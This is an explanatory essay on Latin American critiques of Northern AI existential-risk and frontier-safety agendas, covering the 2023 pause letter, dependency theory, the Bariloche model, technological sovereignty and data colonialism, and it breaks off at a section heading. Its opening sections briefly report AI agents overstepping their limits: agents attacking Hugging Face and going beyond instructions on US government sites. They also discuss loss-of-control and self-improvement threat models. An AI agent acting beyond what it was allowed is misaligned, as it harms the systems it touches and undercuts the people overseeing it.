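# Latin American critiques of existential-risk and frontier-safety agendas from the global North

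## The Northern warnings and the region that answers them

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and officials, most of them in the United States, Britain and Europe, have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause mass death or human extinction. Latin American scholars, journalists, activists and governments have had mixed reactions to these warnings. Many object that the warnings come from the countries that build the technology and profit from it, while AI already harms people in Latin America, for instance in policing. Some have written declarations or raised their objections at diplomatic meetings. A few specialize in catastrophic risk themselves.

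An existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its ability to shape its future, as it would if people survived under machines or rulers they could never remove. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of societies, whether or not humanity survives. The warnings mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but is not one now. A recurring scenario is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. This could happen without malice or consciousness in the machine, if a system pursued its task by means nobody approved and nobody could stop it.

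### Two texts from 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter. It opens by claiming that AI systems able to compete with human intelligence could pose profound risks to society, and that laboratories had entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. Mila, the Quebec institute founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the letter's narrow central demand in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* as an immediate halt, for at least six months, to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

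The signatories accompanied that demand with a longer list of policies, which readers tend to forget. The portion in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* covers auditing and certification, legal liability for harm caused by AI, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions that can cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". Much of this would fit in a programme about present harms.

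Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Bengio also signed. No leading laboratory announced a halt, and Musk announced his own AI laboratory, xAI, that July. In a 31 March FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (2023) conceded that not every signatory fully agreed with the letter, and that some people had maliciously added false names after it leaked early. The list is therefore better evidence of widespread unease than of agreement with any particular line.

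The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* two months later. The statement is a single 22-word sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a moratorium, propose a law or address anyone in particular. According to its preamble, the aim was to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. A statement with so few demands is easy to sign, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), who had not signed the pause letter, all signed this one. So did Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and more than a hundred professors of AI.

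The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* quotes its director, Dan Hendrycks, who listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks and asked governments and industry to "also" confront a threat to human existence. The organisers therefore acknowledged present harms, but critics could fairly attack their order of priority and their decision to circulate a one-sentence statement that named no AI risk except extinction.

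The campaign has continued. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the Future of Life Institute later collected over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

### From letters to tests and thresholds

Meanwhile, the concern behind the letters now has dedicated staff, budgets and procedures. The frontier-safety agenda is the research, company policies and government bodies aimed at severe risks from frontier models. Much of it depends on capability tests. Evaluators give a model tasks in a field where success would be dangerous, such as breaking into computers or planning work with pathogens, and record how far it gets. Sometimes they switch off the safeguards first to see what the model could do without them. A weak result is less informative than a strong one, since better instructions or tools may bring out an ability that the testers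 missed.

Companies tie such results to thresholds. They usually promise that if a model reaches a given level of ability, they will not continue to train, use or release it until they have particular protections in place. The weakness is that each company writes its own rule and can change it.

This is partly why the argument has moved towards law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, measures to pace the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that regulators could block internal training as well as commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

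On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text (lower is better). It would let developers past the first threshold based mainly on monitorability, roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing. OpenAI would use perplexity only alongside other evaluations, and it is an open question whether the measure tracks danger closely enough to support such a rule.

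Governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain opened the first in 2023. The institutes' access to unreleased models has depended largely on the companies' consent, and mandatory testing of the kind Amodei proposes would change that.

By late 2026 the warnings rest on incidents as well as forecasts. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face, and OpenAI temporarily halted development. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports a second halt in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they reposted freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The website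 incidents apparently exposed no confidential data, and OpenAI could still stop the training, so they are good evidence that agents overstep but much weaker evidence of a full loss of control. The companies have nevertheless changed their tone. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. On 30 November Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also cites an estimate by METR, a Californian non-profit that reviewed the company's internal data, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in good part with the help of AI. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026)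 reports that some observers forecast recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and President Trump has said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes".

The people who issue these warnings also sell the product. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The halt is also partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) cites a note in Amodei's essay saying that smaller-scale internal research continues. None of this shows that the concern is insincere, and six weeks is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei says, American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But a reader in Lima who understands the technology still has grounds to distrust the people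 warning about it.

### A region of users

Latin America is mainly a customer in this picture. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, and Amodei describes a two-sided race in which Chinese models are six to twelve months behind American ones. His September 2026 plan relied on companies, democratic governments working with industry, and coordination between Washington and Beijing. The five elements of his November essay are a draft for US federal law.

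The best-known attempt to measure the region's position is the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA, from its Spanish initials). Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) prepares it with ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. The 2025 edition compares 19 countries on more than 100 sub-indicators, grouped under enabling factors; research, development and adoption; and governance. ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025) reports that the region accounts for 14% of the world's visits to AI web services, more than its share of internet users, and ranks third worldwide in downloads of generative AI applications. Visits are a limited measure, though, because a student who asks a free chatbot for a summary counts the same as an engineer who builds a business on it.

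RedCLARA's *Latin America and the Caribbean accelerate the adoption of artificial intelligence*, a summary of the index from the region's academic network, names investment, talent and governance as weak points despite fast adoption. The figure in circulation for the region's share of global AI investment is 1.12%. It still needs checking against the index's methodology, because "AI investment" can mean several things. A count of all capital spending would include a foreign company's data centre in Querétaro and a ministry's grant to a university, while a count of venture capital in start-ups would leave out both. Until that is settled, 1.12% is best treated as a rough estimate. If it is even roughly right, Latin America's share of AI use is far larger than its share of AI investment.

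This leaves the region exposed to decisions it does not make. If OpenAI's safeguards fail, they fail for users in Bogotá as well. A Brazilian legislator can regulate how a foreign company offers its model in Brazil, but has no practical way to place an evaluator inside an office in San Francisco. Some Latin Americans have argued that frontier safety is therefore other people's business, and that the region should spend its effort on harms it can address. Others have argued that a region with so little control over the technology has more reason than most to demand a say in its safety.

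Latin America usually means the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of the Americas, including Cuba and the Dominican Republic. ECLAC's statistics often include the rest of the Caribbean. "North" and "South" refer to positions in the world economy and follow latitude only loosely. Mexico lies in the northern hemisphere, and Australia normally counts as part of the North. In the dispute over AI risk, the North is chiefly the United States, Canada, Britain and western Europe, where most of the warnings originated. The South is the larger group of poorer or formerly colonized countries that mostly buy or adapt technology from elsewhere. China fits neither group well because it builds frontier models but presents itself as a developing country. Some of Latin America's critics teach at Northern universities, and some Latin Americans work on catastrophic risk in Northern institutes.

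The term "Latin American" needs just as much care. A government that courts foreign data centres, a start-up that resells access to a foreign model and a movement that fights police cameras may be in the same city and want incompatible things. Brazil and Mexico hold about half of the region's people, so a regional total can largely reflect those two countries. Even the *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* is not an official position, since Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026) state in it that the opinions are their own and may differ from those of the United Nations or the countries it represents.

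### What each kind of evidence can answer

The region answers the warnings in very different forms, and using one form to settle a question that belongs to another causes much confusion.

- Theoretical writing can explain why a Northern safety agenda might look like an old relation of dependence, and a reader can check whether the argument holds together. It cannot establish how many people share the view, or whether the effects it predicts have occurred.
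- Experiments can test whether reading about an AI catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. The result holds for the people in the sample and for the attention of individuals, which is some distance from budgets and laws.
- Field data, such as records of arrests after a facial-recognition match, can show how large a present harm is and who bears it. They have no bearing on how likely a future catastrophe is.
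- Press coverage reveals what readers could learn, when, and from whom. What they made of it is a matter for surveys, where the wording of a question can move the answer a long way.
- Collective declarations record what a group was willing to sign. As with the pause letter, a signature may cover a good deal of private disagreement.
- Bills, national strategies and ministerial documents show what officials have put in writing, and the diplomatic record, including the AI summits, shows what governments would accept in company. Neither is proof that anyone carried it out.
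- A map of the field by someone inside it can identify the Latin Americans who work on catastrophic risk. It will tend to favour the people its maker already knows.

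## Dependency theory and technological sovereignty

Dependency theory attributes the underdevelopment of poorer economies to their subordinate place in a world economy run from richer ones. Latin American economists and sociologists developed it between the late 1940s and the 1970s, with grain, copper and cars in mind. Critics of the AI industry have returned to it because Latin America again seems to be in a subordinate position, supplying inputs and customers while companies elsewhere decide what to build and what to charge for it.

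### Prebisch and the terms of trade

In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch (1950) argued that trade had not spread the benefits of industrial progress to countries that specialised in food and raw materials. The standard argument for free trade in the 1940s was that these countries would not lose by specialising, because progress in foreign factories would make manufactured goods cheaper. Prebisch's essay, written for the United Nations commission now called ECLAC, divided the world economy into a centre of industrial countries and a periphery that sold them primary goods.

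Prebisch drew his evidence from British import and export prices. The quantity of manufactures that a fixed quantity of primary goods could buy fell from an index of 100 in 1876–80 to 62 in 1931–35, and stood at 68.7 in 1946–47. For countries that exported primary goods and imported manufactures, this index measures the terms of trade, the ratio of export to import prices. Prebisch thought it should have risen. If technical progress was faster in industry than in farming and mining, and prices had followed costs, manufactures would have become cheaper relative to primary goods.

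He illustrated this with an invented example in which productivity rises from 100 to 120 in primary production and from 100 to 160 in industry. Each contributes equally to the finished product, so overall productivity rises from 100 to 140. If prices follow costs, a unit of the primary good buys 16.7% more finished products than before. The periphery now has 120 units to sell instead of 100, so it can buy 140 finished products, and the two sides share the gain equally. If incomes in industry instead rise faster than productivity, while incomes in the periphery only keep pace with productivity, the periphery's 120 units buy 112 finished products and industrial producers can buy 168.

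Prebisch traced the difference in incomes between the centre and the periphery to the business cycle. In a boom, the prices of raw materials climb faster than those of manufactures, and the periphery does well for a while. Part of the centre's profits goes into higher wages, which trade unions defend when the slump comes. Because incomes at the centre are hard to cut, the pressure to lower costs moves to the periphery, where farm and mine workers are poorly organised. Stronger unions there would not have solved the problem, in his view, because the centre would have bought less until incomes in the periphery fell anyway.

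Prebisch's statistics were weaker than his argument. He regretted that his price indexes ignored changes in the quality of manufactures. A tractor made in 1938, for example, could do work that no machine could do in 1876. The United Nations study behind his figures also noted that there were almost no data comparing productivity growth in primary production and industry. It inferred that industry had progressed faster because living standards had risen faster in industrial countries, which comes close to assuming what needed explaining.

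### Dependence with factories

Love's *Raul Prebisch and the Origins of the Doctrine of Unequal Exchange* traces the Latin American dependency tradition directly to Prebisch. But by the 1960s São Paulo and Buenos Aires had plenty of factories, many of them foreign-owned, and his successors doubted that industry alone would solve the problem.

The Brazilian economist Theotonio dos Santos defined dependence as a situation in which the expansion of one economy conditions the development of another that is subject to it. He thought dependence had changed form since the colonial period, when it rested on trade monopolies. Industrialising countries of the 1960s depended on technology, and had to earn foreign currency to buy machines and license patents held by foreign companies.

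*Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), by the sociologists Fernando Henrique Cardoso, later president of Brazil, and Enzo Faletto, argued that dependence does not have to mean stagnation, because a country can grow quickly under foreign capital if local business owners and officials gain from the arrangement. Cardoso and Faletto therefore studied the alliances inside each country and who was left out of them. Ruy Mauro Marini's more radical *Dialéctica de la dependencia* (1973) argued that employers in the periphery make up for the value they lose in exchange with the centre by overworking and underpaying their workers. On Marini's account, growth deepens the problem and only a break with capitalism would end it.

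These versions of dependency theory lead to different expectations about AI. Someone following Cardoso and Faletto would expect a foreign data centre to bring real growth, and would ask which local groups negotiated it and on what terms. Someone following Marini would first examine the wages of the people who label training data.

Argentine scientists meanwhile asked similar questions about research. Jorge Sábato, a metallurgist, described government, industry and research institutions as a triangle. He and Natalio Botana argued that a country could make its own technological decisions only if all three were connected. The mathematician Oscar Varsavsky attacked colleagues for choosing problems that would get them published in foreign journals. Amílcar Herrera, a geologist, distinguished a government's declared science policy from the policy implicit in its economic choices. For example, a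 ministry may fund excellent physicists to no effect if local industry buys all its technology abroad.

Together these writers developed the idea of technological sovereignty, a country's or region's ability to choose, build, govern and refuse the technology it depends on. A country can have some of these abilities without the others.

### The Bariloche model

In 1970 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with humanity's long-term problems, discussed a computer model of the world by Dennis Meadows and his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at a meeting in Rio de Janeiro. The model became the basis of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned that continued growth in population and industry would exhaust resources or poison the environment, and end in collapse within about a century. Latin Americans at the meeting disputed the model's premises and asked the Bariloche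 Foundation, an Argentine research institute, to build a different one. Herrera directed the project, and Sábato was on the founding committee. According to Herrera's preface to *Latin American World Model* (Bruckmann 1976), the proceedings of a conference on the project, the Club itself funded the feasibility study and a Canadian agency funded the rest.

In *Catastrophe or New Society?*, Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976) answered the warning of a coming collapse by writing that "the catastrophe predicted is already a reality for the majority of mankind." They meant hunger, illiteracy, early death and bad housing, and they estimated that nearly two-thirds of humanity lived in poverty. Herrera had been blunter in his 1974 presentation, which Bruckmann printed, saying he saw no reason to wait 80 or 100 years until shortages or pollution reached the rich countries.

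The team then examined the physical claim, pointing out that statistics on mineral reserves count only what companies have found worth looking for at current prices. For most minerals, the world had used more since 1900 than the reserves known in that year, yet known reserves had grown. The team concluded that the obstacles to a decent life for everyone were political and social.

Their mathematical model was meant to show that such a life was materially possible. It splits the world into the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. Each bloc divides its workers and capital among food, housing, education, capital goods and all other consumption. The American economist William Nordhaus (1975), in *World Modelling from the Bottom Up*, gives the formula for each sector's output in a preliminary version:

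Q = K^a × (L × A)^(1−a)

Here Q is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the productivity of labour, and a (between 0 and 1) is the weight of capital. A sector short of machines can partly compensate with more workers. At each step the program chooses the allocation that gives the highest life expectancy at birth. Birth rates fall as living conditions improve, so the model calculates population.

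Herrera and colleagues assumed, rather than forecast, that from 1980 every bloc would move towards an egalitarian, essentially socialist society without private ownership of land or the means of production. On that assumption, they calculated when each bloc could meet everyone's basic needs, largely from its own resources.

| Bloc | Incomes shared equally | Existing income inequality kept | Technical progress ends in 2000 |
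|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Needs met by 1992 | About 2043 | Needs met later; income per head in 2060 about a fifth as high |
| Africa | Needs met by 2008 | About 2046 | Economy collapses |
| Asia | Needs not met; 2020 if crop yields are higher | No date given | Economy collapses |

The half-century gap in the first row is the team's main finding. To meet everyone's basic needs, Latin America needed an average income of $809 a head, in 1960 dollars, with equal sharing, and about $4,045 with the existing distribution. The team's model still had limits, since Asia ran out of farmland in the standard run. The team did not explain how the world would become egalitarian, which they said was outside their aim. The world did not adopt their programme in 1980, so the dates cannot be checked against what happened.

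Nordhaus reviewed the version the team presented in 1974. He found the priority it gave to present misery convincing, and thought it significantly better than the models behind *The Limits to Growth*. But he objected that maximising life expectancy one year at a time ignores how today's choices affect later years. The team had kept the program from consuming everything at once by forcing investment into a narrow band, a restriction he saw no good reason for. The model in the 1976 book still optimises one year at a time.

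His other main objection, that the preliminary model assumed no technical progress, mattered more. In that model, Africa and Asia escaped decline only with aid from the rich countries. When the team added technical progress in response, every bloc met its basic needs quickly without aid. The book made technical progress part of its standard run and concluded that aid was marginal rather than decisive.

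### From grain to data

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, Massare (2023) connected the vocabulary of dependency theory with the new dispute over AI in *Automatización y dependencia*, published in the Southern Cone edition of *Le Monde diplomatique*. He quotes Luciana Benotti, a computational linguist at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, who said that Latin Americans contribute raw data and receive AI much as they export grain and import processed food. She added that countries would at some point have to discuss how to tax the profits that companies make from this raw material.

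The comparison is a good description of who adds the value. It is less good as economics. A tonne of wheat that leaves Rosario is gone, but a newspaper archive that OpenAI has copied is still in Buenos Aires, and an Argentine university could train on it too if it had the computers and the staff. Wheat also has a price. Most people hand over their data in return for a free service, so there is no export price to set against the price of AI, and a tax would require somebody to estimate how much one country's text adds to a model trained on half the internet. (Whether the taking is itself a continuation of colonial rule is a question for the thesis of data colonialism.)

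Prebisch's argument fits paid work better. *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024), a working document by Mexican AI experts, lists the natural resources, data, cheap labour and consumers that many Southern countries contribute to AI. Those countries have no prominent place in global AI governance. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, an opinion essay from February 2026, adds that middle-income countries may host data centres they have no power to govern, or import applications that displace local firms. The essay offers no data, and its examples are hypothetical.

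The most developed application of the theory to technology companies comes from Cecilia Rikap, an Argentine economist who works in London. She calls companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft intellectual monopolies because, besides doing their own research, they organise and profit from knowledge that universities, start-ups and open-source programmers produce. She and the innovation economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall compare the companies' co-authors on scientific papers with the co-owners of their patents, and find that the companies publish with a great many universities but share ownership of very few patents.

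This is evidence that rewards are divided unequally, and it locates the source of power in control over knowledge, which Prebisch did not examine. But it measures the companies' position only indirectly. Anyone can read a published paper, including the university's other partners and the company's rivals, and much of what protects a frontier laboratory (trade secrets, chips, engineers, the habits of its users) never appears in a patent register.

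### When AI gets cheaper

An example with small, invented figures shows where the terms-of-trade argument holds and where it fails. A worker in Medellín labels images for a foreign AI company and subscribes to a chatbot.

| | Year 1 | Year 6, same AI price | Year 6, cheaper AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images labelled per hour | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Pay per 1,000 images | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| Hourly earnings | $4 | $4 | $4 |
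| Monthly subscription | $20 | $20 | $2 |
| Images needed to pay for it | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Hours needed to pay for it | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

By year 6 she works twice as fast, but competition among labellers has halved the pay per label. In the middle column her terms of trade have halved, so an hour of her work buys as much AI as before. The whole gain from her extra speed has gone to the company that buys the labels, which is the pattern Prebisch described.

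The right-hand column is closer to what has happened to AI prices. The price of any given level of ability has fallen steeply since 2022 because newer models do the old tasks with far less computing. An hour's wage for labelling now buys ten times as much AI as it did in year 1, although the wage itself has not changed. Dependency theory's claim about prices therefore fails here. The quality problem that Prebisch noted weakens the claim further, since today's two-dollar product may well be better than the old twenty-dollar one.

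A defender can answer that the newest models stay expensive, and that a firm in Medellín competes with firms that use them. This is true, but it is a weaker complaint because it concerns the firm's position relative to its competitors, and the firm is still better off than before.

A provider's profit from the region can rise even as its prices fall. Suppose that in year 1 it has a million subscribers there at $20 a month, and serving each costs $15. It earns $5 million a month. In year 6 it has ten million subscribers at $2, and serving each costs 50 cents. The region's total bill is still $20 million a month, but the provider's profit has tripled to $15 million and ten times as many people rely on it. If the provider instead sells below cost to win customers, its investors subsidize users in the region for as long as they are willing to cover the losses. A falling price therefore neither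 confirms nor refutes the claim that AI drains profit from the region. Testing that claim requires figures on margins by country.

Price matters least in determining whether a country controls the technology it uses. Modern Diplomacy describes a hypothetical government that buys cameras and predictive policing software on foreign credit. When citizens ask about false matches, officials reply that the code is a trade secret, and challenging the vendor would put the financing and updates at risk. In a second scenario, a country runs its ports and power grid on a foreign company's AI platform and loses access during a diplomatic or commercial dispute. If anything, cheap software makes both outcomes more likely, because a low price encourages a ministry to build more of its work around the product.

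Dependency theory therefore holds up mainly as a claim about control, and more doubtfully as one about profits. In this form it can at least be tested. The claim about control would be much weaker if Latin American users could switch suppliers within weeks at little cost, and if several suppliers from different countries competed for them.

### What the theory makes of extinction warnings

A reader trained in dependency theory first asks who would hold power under the proposed remedies. On this view, a pause or a limit on the most capable models would lock in the ranking of countries at the moment it begins. Testing and auditing requirements would cost a small newcomer relatively more than they would cost OpenAI. If Washington and a few companies write the rules, countries on the periphery would again have to accept terms set elsewhere. Massare described most of the world as a spectator to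 the contest between the United States and China, and reported that critics of the pause letter suspected Musk of a personal interest in delay.

How much safety regulation would hurt the region depends on the rule. No Latin American laboratory is close to training a frontier model, so rules that apply only to frontier models would take away little that the region now has. Restrictions on openly released models would hurt far more, because local researchers and firms build on these models. A critic who objects to all safety regulation as a barrier to entry overlooks this difference.

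The Bariloche project is a useful analogy, though its team was writing about minerals and food. In both disputes, experts in rich countries draw on the authority of technical work to warn of a future collapse and call for restraint. Latin Americans reply that disaster has already reached the poor and that the real subject is the distribution of power. The Bariloche work also considered what would happen if technology stopped advancing. When Herrera and colleagues ended technical progress in their model, the developed countries still met their basic needs on time, while Africa and Asia collapsed. They concluded that the Third World could not do without continued progress, though it need not follow the same path as before. The pause letter asked for far less than an end to all technical progress, so this result has little bearing on it. The result does show why people in poorer countries might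 respond differently from those in rich ones to a general appeal to slow technology down.

But the comparison also shows a gap in the dependency reading of AI. Herrera believed that theories of scarcity served the powerful, and in the 1974 presentation he said that Malthus's theory had suited Britain's dominant classes. His team still examined the data on mineral reserves, energy supply and pollution, because a self-interested forecast can be correct. The equivalent today would be a technical examination of how likely loss of control is. The theory of centre and periphery can explain why Anthropic's warnings get more attention than complaints about the police from residents of a Brazilian favela, but it offers no way to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

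Prebisch faulted the economics of the great countries for its "false sense of universality". In the same footnote, he insisted that Latin American economists needed to know its theories well, and that knowing other people's ideas was different from mental subjection to them. His advice implies that a Latin American critic of frontier safety should be able to read a capability evaluation and say what is wrong with it.

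Dependency theory also gives countries on the periphery a reason to take the dangers of frontier AI seriously, because these countries bear risks that others choose. Some critics and some safety advocates agree on this.

### Sovereignty and its price

Ricaurte and colleagues propose that Mexico pursue technological sovereignty through public investment in computing, data centres and telecommunications, through specialised training, and through cooperation with other Latin American countries. They also want public bodies to decide openly whether to use AI at all, and to avoid simple technical answers to complex social problems. The power to refuse AI is the part of sovereignty that costs the least, but enthusiasts for national models often forget it.

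Latam-GPT is the region's best-known attempt to build its own language model. CENIA, the Chilean centre behind the ILIA index, leads the project with universities and other institutions in several countries. The model is meant to be open, to draw on material from the region, and to handle the region's history, institutions and varieties of Spanish and Portuguese better than foreign products do. Such a project can give Latin Americans a say over the training data and the conditions of release, as well as experience they would not get by subscribing to a foreign product. It still leaves them dependent on foreign chips, and it cannot match the billions of dollars that frontier laboratories spend.

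A public model also brings duties that its users could previously leave to OpenAI. Someone has to test whether it gives dangerous instructions and whether it invents facts about Bolivian law. Tests of an open model must include a version without safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model can remove them. If the model is well behind the frontier, errors and prejudice are much more likely to do damage than catastrophic misuse, but the maker still has to check whether such misuse is possible.

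Critics of the sovereignty programme point out that open models already make much of it unnecessary. Benotti herself told Massare that it is a lie that local AI is expensive, because so much software is open. She saw an opportunity in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a purpose such as handling a particular variety of Spanish. Americas Quarterly presented the Chinese model DeepSeek as a chance for the region to seize AI on its own terms, but with new risks of dependency. Both the opportunity and the risks seem real. A university in Córdoba that has downloaded a model won't suddenly lose access to it, because the company cannot recall the copy. But the company may keep the next version closed, and the university still needs hardware to run the one it has.

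A simpler objection to the dependency argument is that Latin Americans use foreign AI because it helps them. The region's heavy use of AI services suggests that many people find them worth their time. It would be a mistake to conclude from dependency theory that these users gain nothing, and Cardoso and Faletto would not have done so. They asked how the gains and the power to make decisions are divided. For example, a student in Quito may learn a great deal from a chatbot but have no way to influence its rules.

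The cost of import substitution, the replacement of foreign goods by local production, is the hardest objection to answer. A text published by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, summarises the liberal case that countries prosper when they specialise, import more productive technology and keep tariffs low. Brazil tried the alternative, reserving much of its computer market for local manufacturers for years, until the early 1990s. The policy trained engineers, but buyers paid more for machines that lagged behind foreign ones. Similar protection for AI would raise costs for every hospital and small firm that uses it.

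Prebisch's own work is a better guide to technological sovereignty than some of his admirers are. He called industrialisation a means of raising living standards and warned that beyond a certain point it could reduce productivity. He thought Latin American countries needed more foreign trade and had to judge every use of scarce capital strictly. He also complained that neighbouring countries were attempting the same industries, each for a market too small to support them, a mistake that building nineteen national language models would repeat.

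His cautions suggest spending on the parts of AI where dependence is most dangerous and independence is affordable. Several countries could share computing facilities and a team that tests foreign models in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. A health ministry that buys a foreign system could require the vendor to return the ministry's records in a standard format when the contract ends. That clause costs far less than building a national model, and without it the ministry may be unable to leave the vendor.

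## Data colonialism and decolonial readings of catastrophe

When a health ministry gets its records back from a foreign vendor, the vendor keeps what it has learned from them. A dependency theorist would attribute this to weak bargaining power. Couldry and Mejias (2018), in *Data colonialism*, saw such cases as the latest form of colonialism. They argued that taking data from human life continues the colonial taking of land, labour and resources that began five centuries ago. Nick Couldry is a British sociologist of the media, and Ulises Mejias teaches communication studies in New York state. Their thesis, known as data colonialism, owes a good deal to the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, and Latin American scholars have both adopted and attacked it.

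### What the companies take

In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) argue that companies appropriate human life itself, after rearranging it so that it leaves records they can use. They reject the slogan that data is the new oil. Oil lies in the ground whether or not anyone drills for it, but a record of somebody's bus journey exists only because a company or a city built a card or a phone that logs it.

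Couldry and Mejias compare what they call "data relations" to labour relations. A father in Guadalajara, for example, might join a messaging service because his daughter's school uses it, and accept terms he has not read. Nobody forces him, much as nobody forces a worker to take one particular job. The other party is what they call the social quantification sector, which consists of device makers, platforms, data brokers such as Equifax, companies such as Uber that match buyers with sellers, and any ordinary firm that closely tracks its own deliveries. Because this tracking is so widespread, they think it matters little whether he deletes the app.

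Companies can also draw conclusions about people who never shared their data. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people in a district let an app record their movements, and a lender finds that those who leave home before five in the morning fall behind on loans more often. The lender can then set the other 100 people's loan rates according to their work shifts and the streets they live on. Paying the 900 for their data would not help the other 100. Couldry and Mejias oppose such payments because they would make taking people's data respectable. They would presumably object to the tax on AI profits that Benotti brought up for the same reason.

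### Colonial or merely capitalist

The better-known name for this is surveillance capitalism, from a 2019 book by the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff. Couldry and Mejias find the term too narrow because it suggests that the problem is a few rogue companies that reform could correct. The only precedent they see for so large an increase in what businesses can exploit is the European seizure of the Americas. They add that colonial profits made industrial capitalism possible, so the taking of data may lead to a form of capitalism that nobody can yet describe.

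Their last reason concerns how those who take things justify taking them. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party and looked back fondly on the colonial order, argued that conquest broke the existing law and then became law. In his account, the conquerors' maps gave them legal title because the maps supposedly proved their superior rationality. Couldry and Mejias see the same justification in companies that claim a right to whatever they have the means to collect and analyse.

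This part of the argument has held up well. Chatbot developers copied books and news archives, and judges only later began to decide whether they had been entitled to. Courts have not simply approved the copying, though, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. The comparison of scale is much harder to check, since there is no common unit for silver from Potosí and a decade of search histories, and the claim about capitalism's next stage is a forecast.

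In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2021) insist that they mean "colonialism" literally. Since the resource is human life, they think extraction can happen anywhere, including a warehouse in Ohio, though its effects are worse in places shaped by the older colonialism. They also treat China as a second centre of the system alongside the West, which makes their thesis hard to fit into a simple account of North against South.

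### Coloniality

Spain had lost its mainland American colonies by the 1820s, but the descendants of the people it had conquered mostly stayed poor and had little say in government. Quijano called the racial and intellectual hierarchies that outlast formal colonial rule "coloniality". He argued that the conquerors used race to decide who did which work. They enslaved Africans, exacted forced labour from Indigenous people and kept paid work largely for Europeans. He also argued that they mistook their own way of knowing for the only rational one.

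Couldry and Mejias see the modern counterpart as the belief that only collecting and processing data on a huge scale can make the world intelligible. But they give this less weight than Quijano would. Their thesis is mainly about extraction, and a government could end foreign extraction by nationalising the data but still rank its citizens by the same methods.

Paola Ricaurte, of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, focuses on the hierarchy of knowledge. In a 2019 article that Couldry and Mejias discuss, she traced "epistemic violence" against women, Indigenous peoples and ethnic groups from the conquest to present data practices. The phrase means treating what these people know as if it did not count. A health chatbot, for example, may reproduce American clinical guidelines in detail but nothing of a Zapotec midwife's practice, because nobody wrote it down in a form that developers collect.

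By 2026 Ricaurte was applying the charge to the whole industry. González (2026) reports her remarks at a Vatican conference on AI and human dignity, where she was one of eight invited experts and the only Latin American. She said that "the entire AI lifecycle involves various forms of extractivism," from mining to data. Extractivism here means the large-scale extraction of resources for maximum profit. She warned that because of biased systems, people can lose a job, credit or medical care, go to prison for a crime they did not commit, or be killed in war. AI can cause all of these harms without becoming more capable. She asked for strict regulation and public investment, and wanted AI to be a public good.

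Using one word for both mining and data collection has the same problem as Benotti's comparison with grain, because collecting data, unlike mining, does not use up what is taken. Ricaurte also said that large-scale extraction and exploitation drive most of today's record accumulation of wealth. This may be true, but the claim would need figures to support it.

### The Brazilian version

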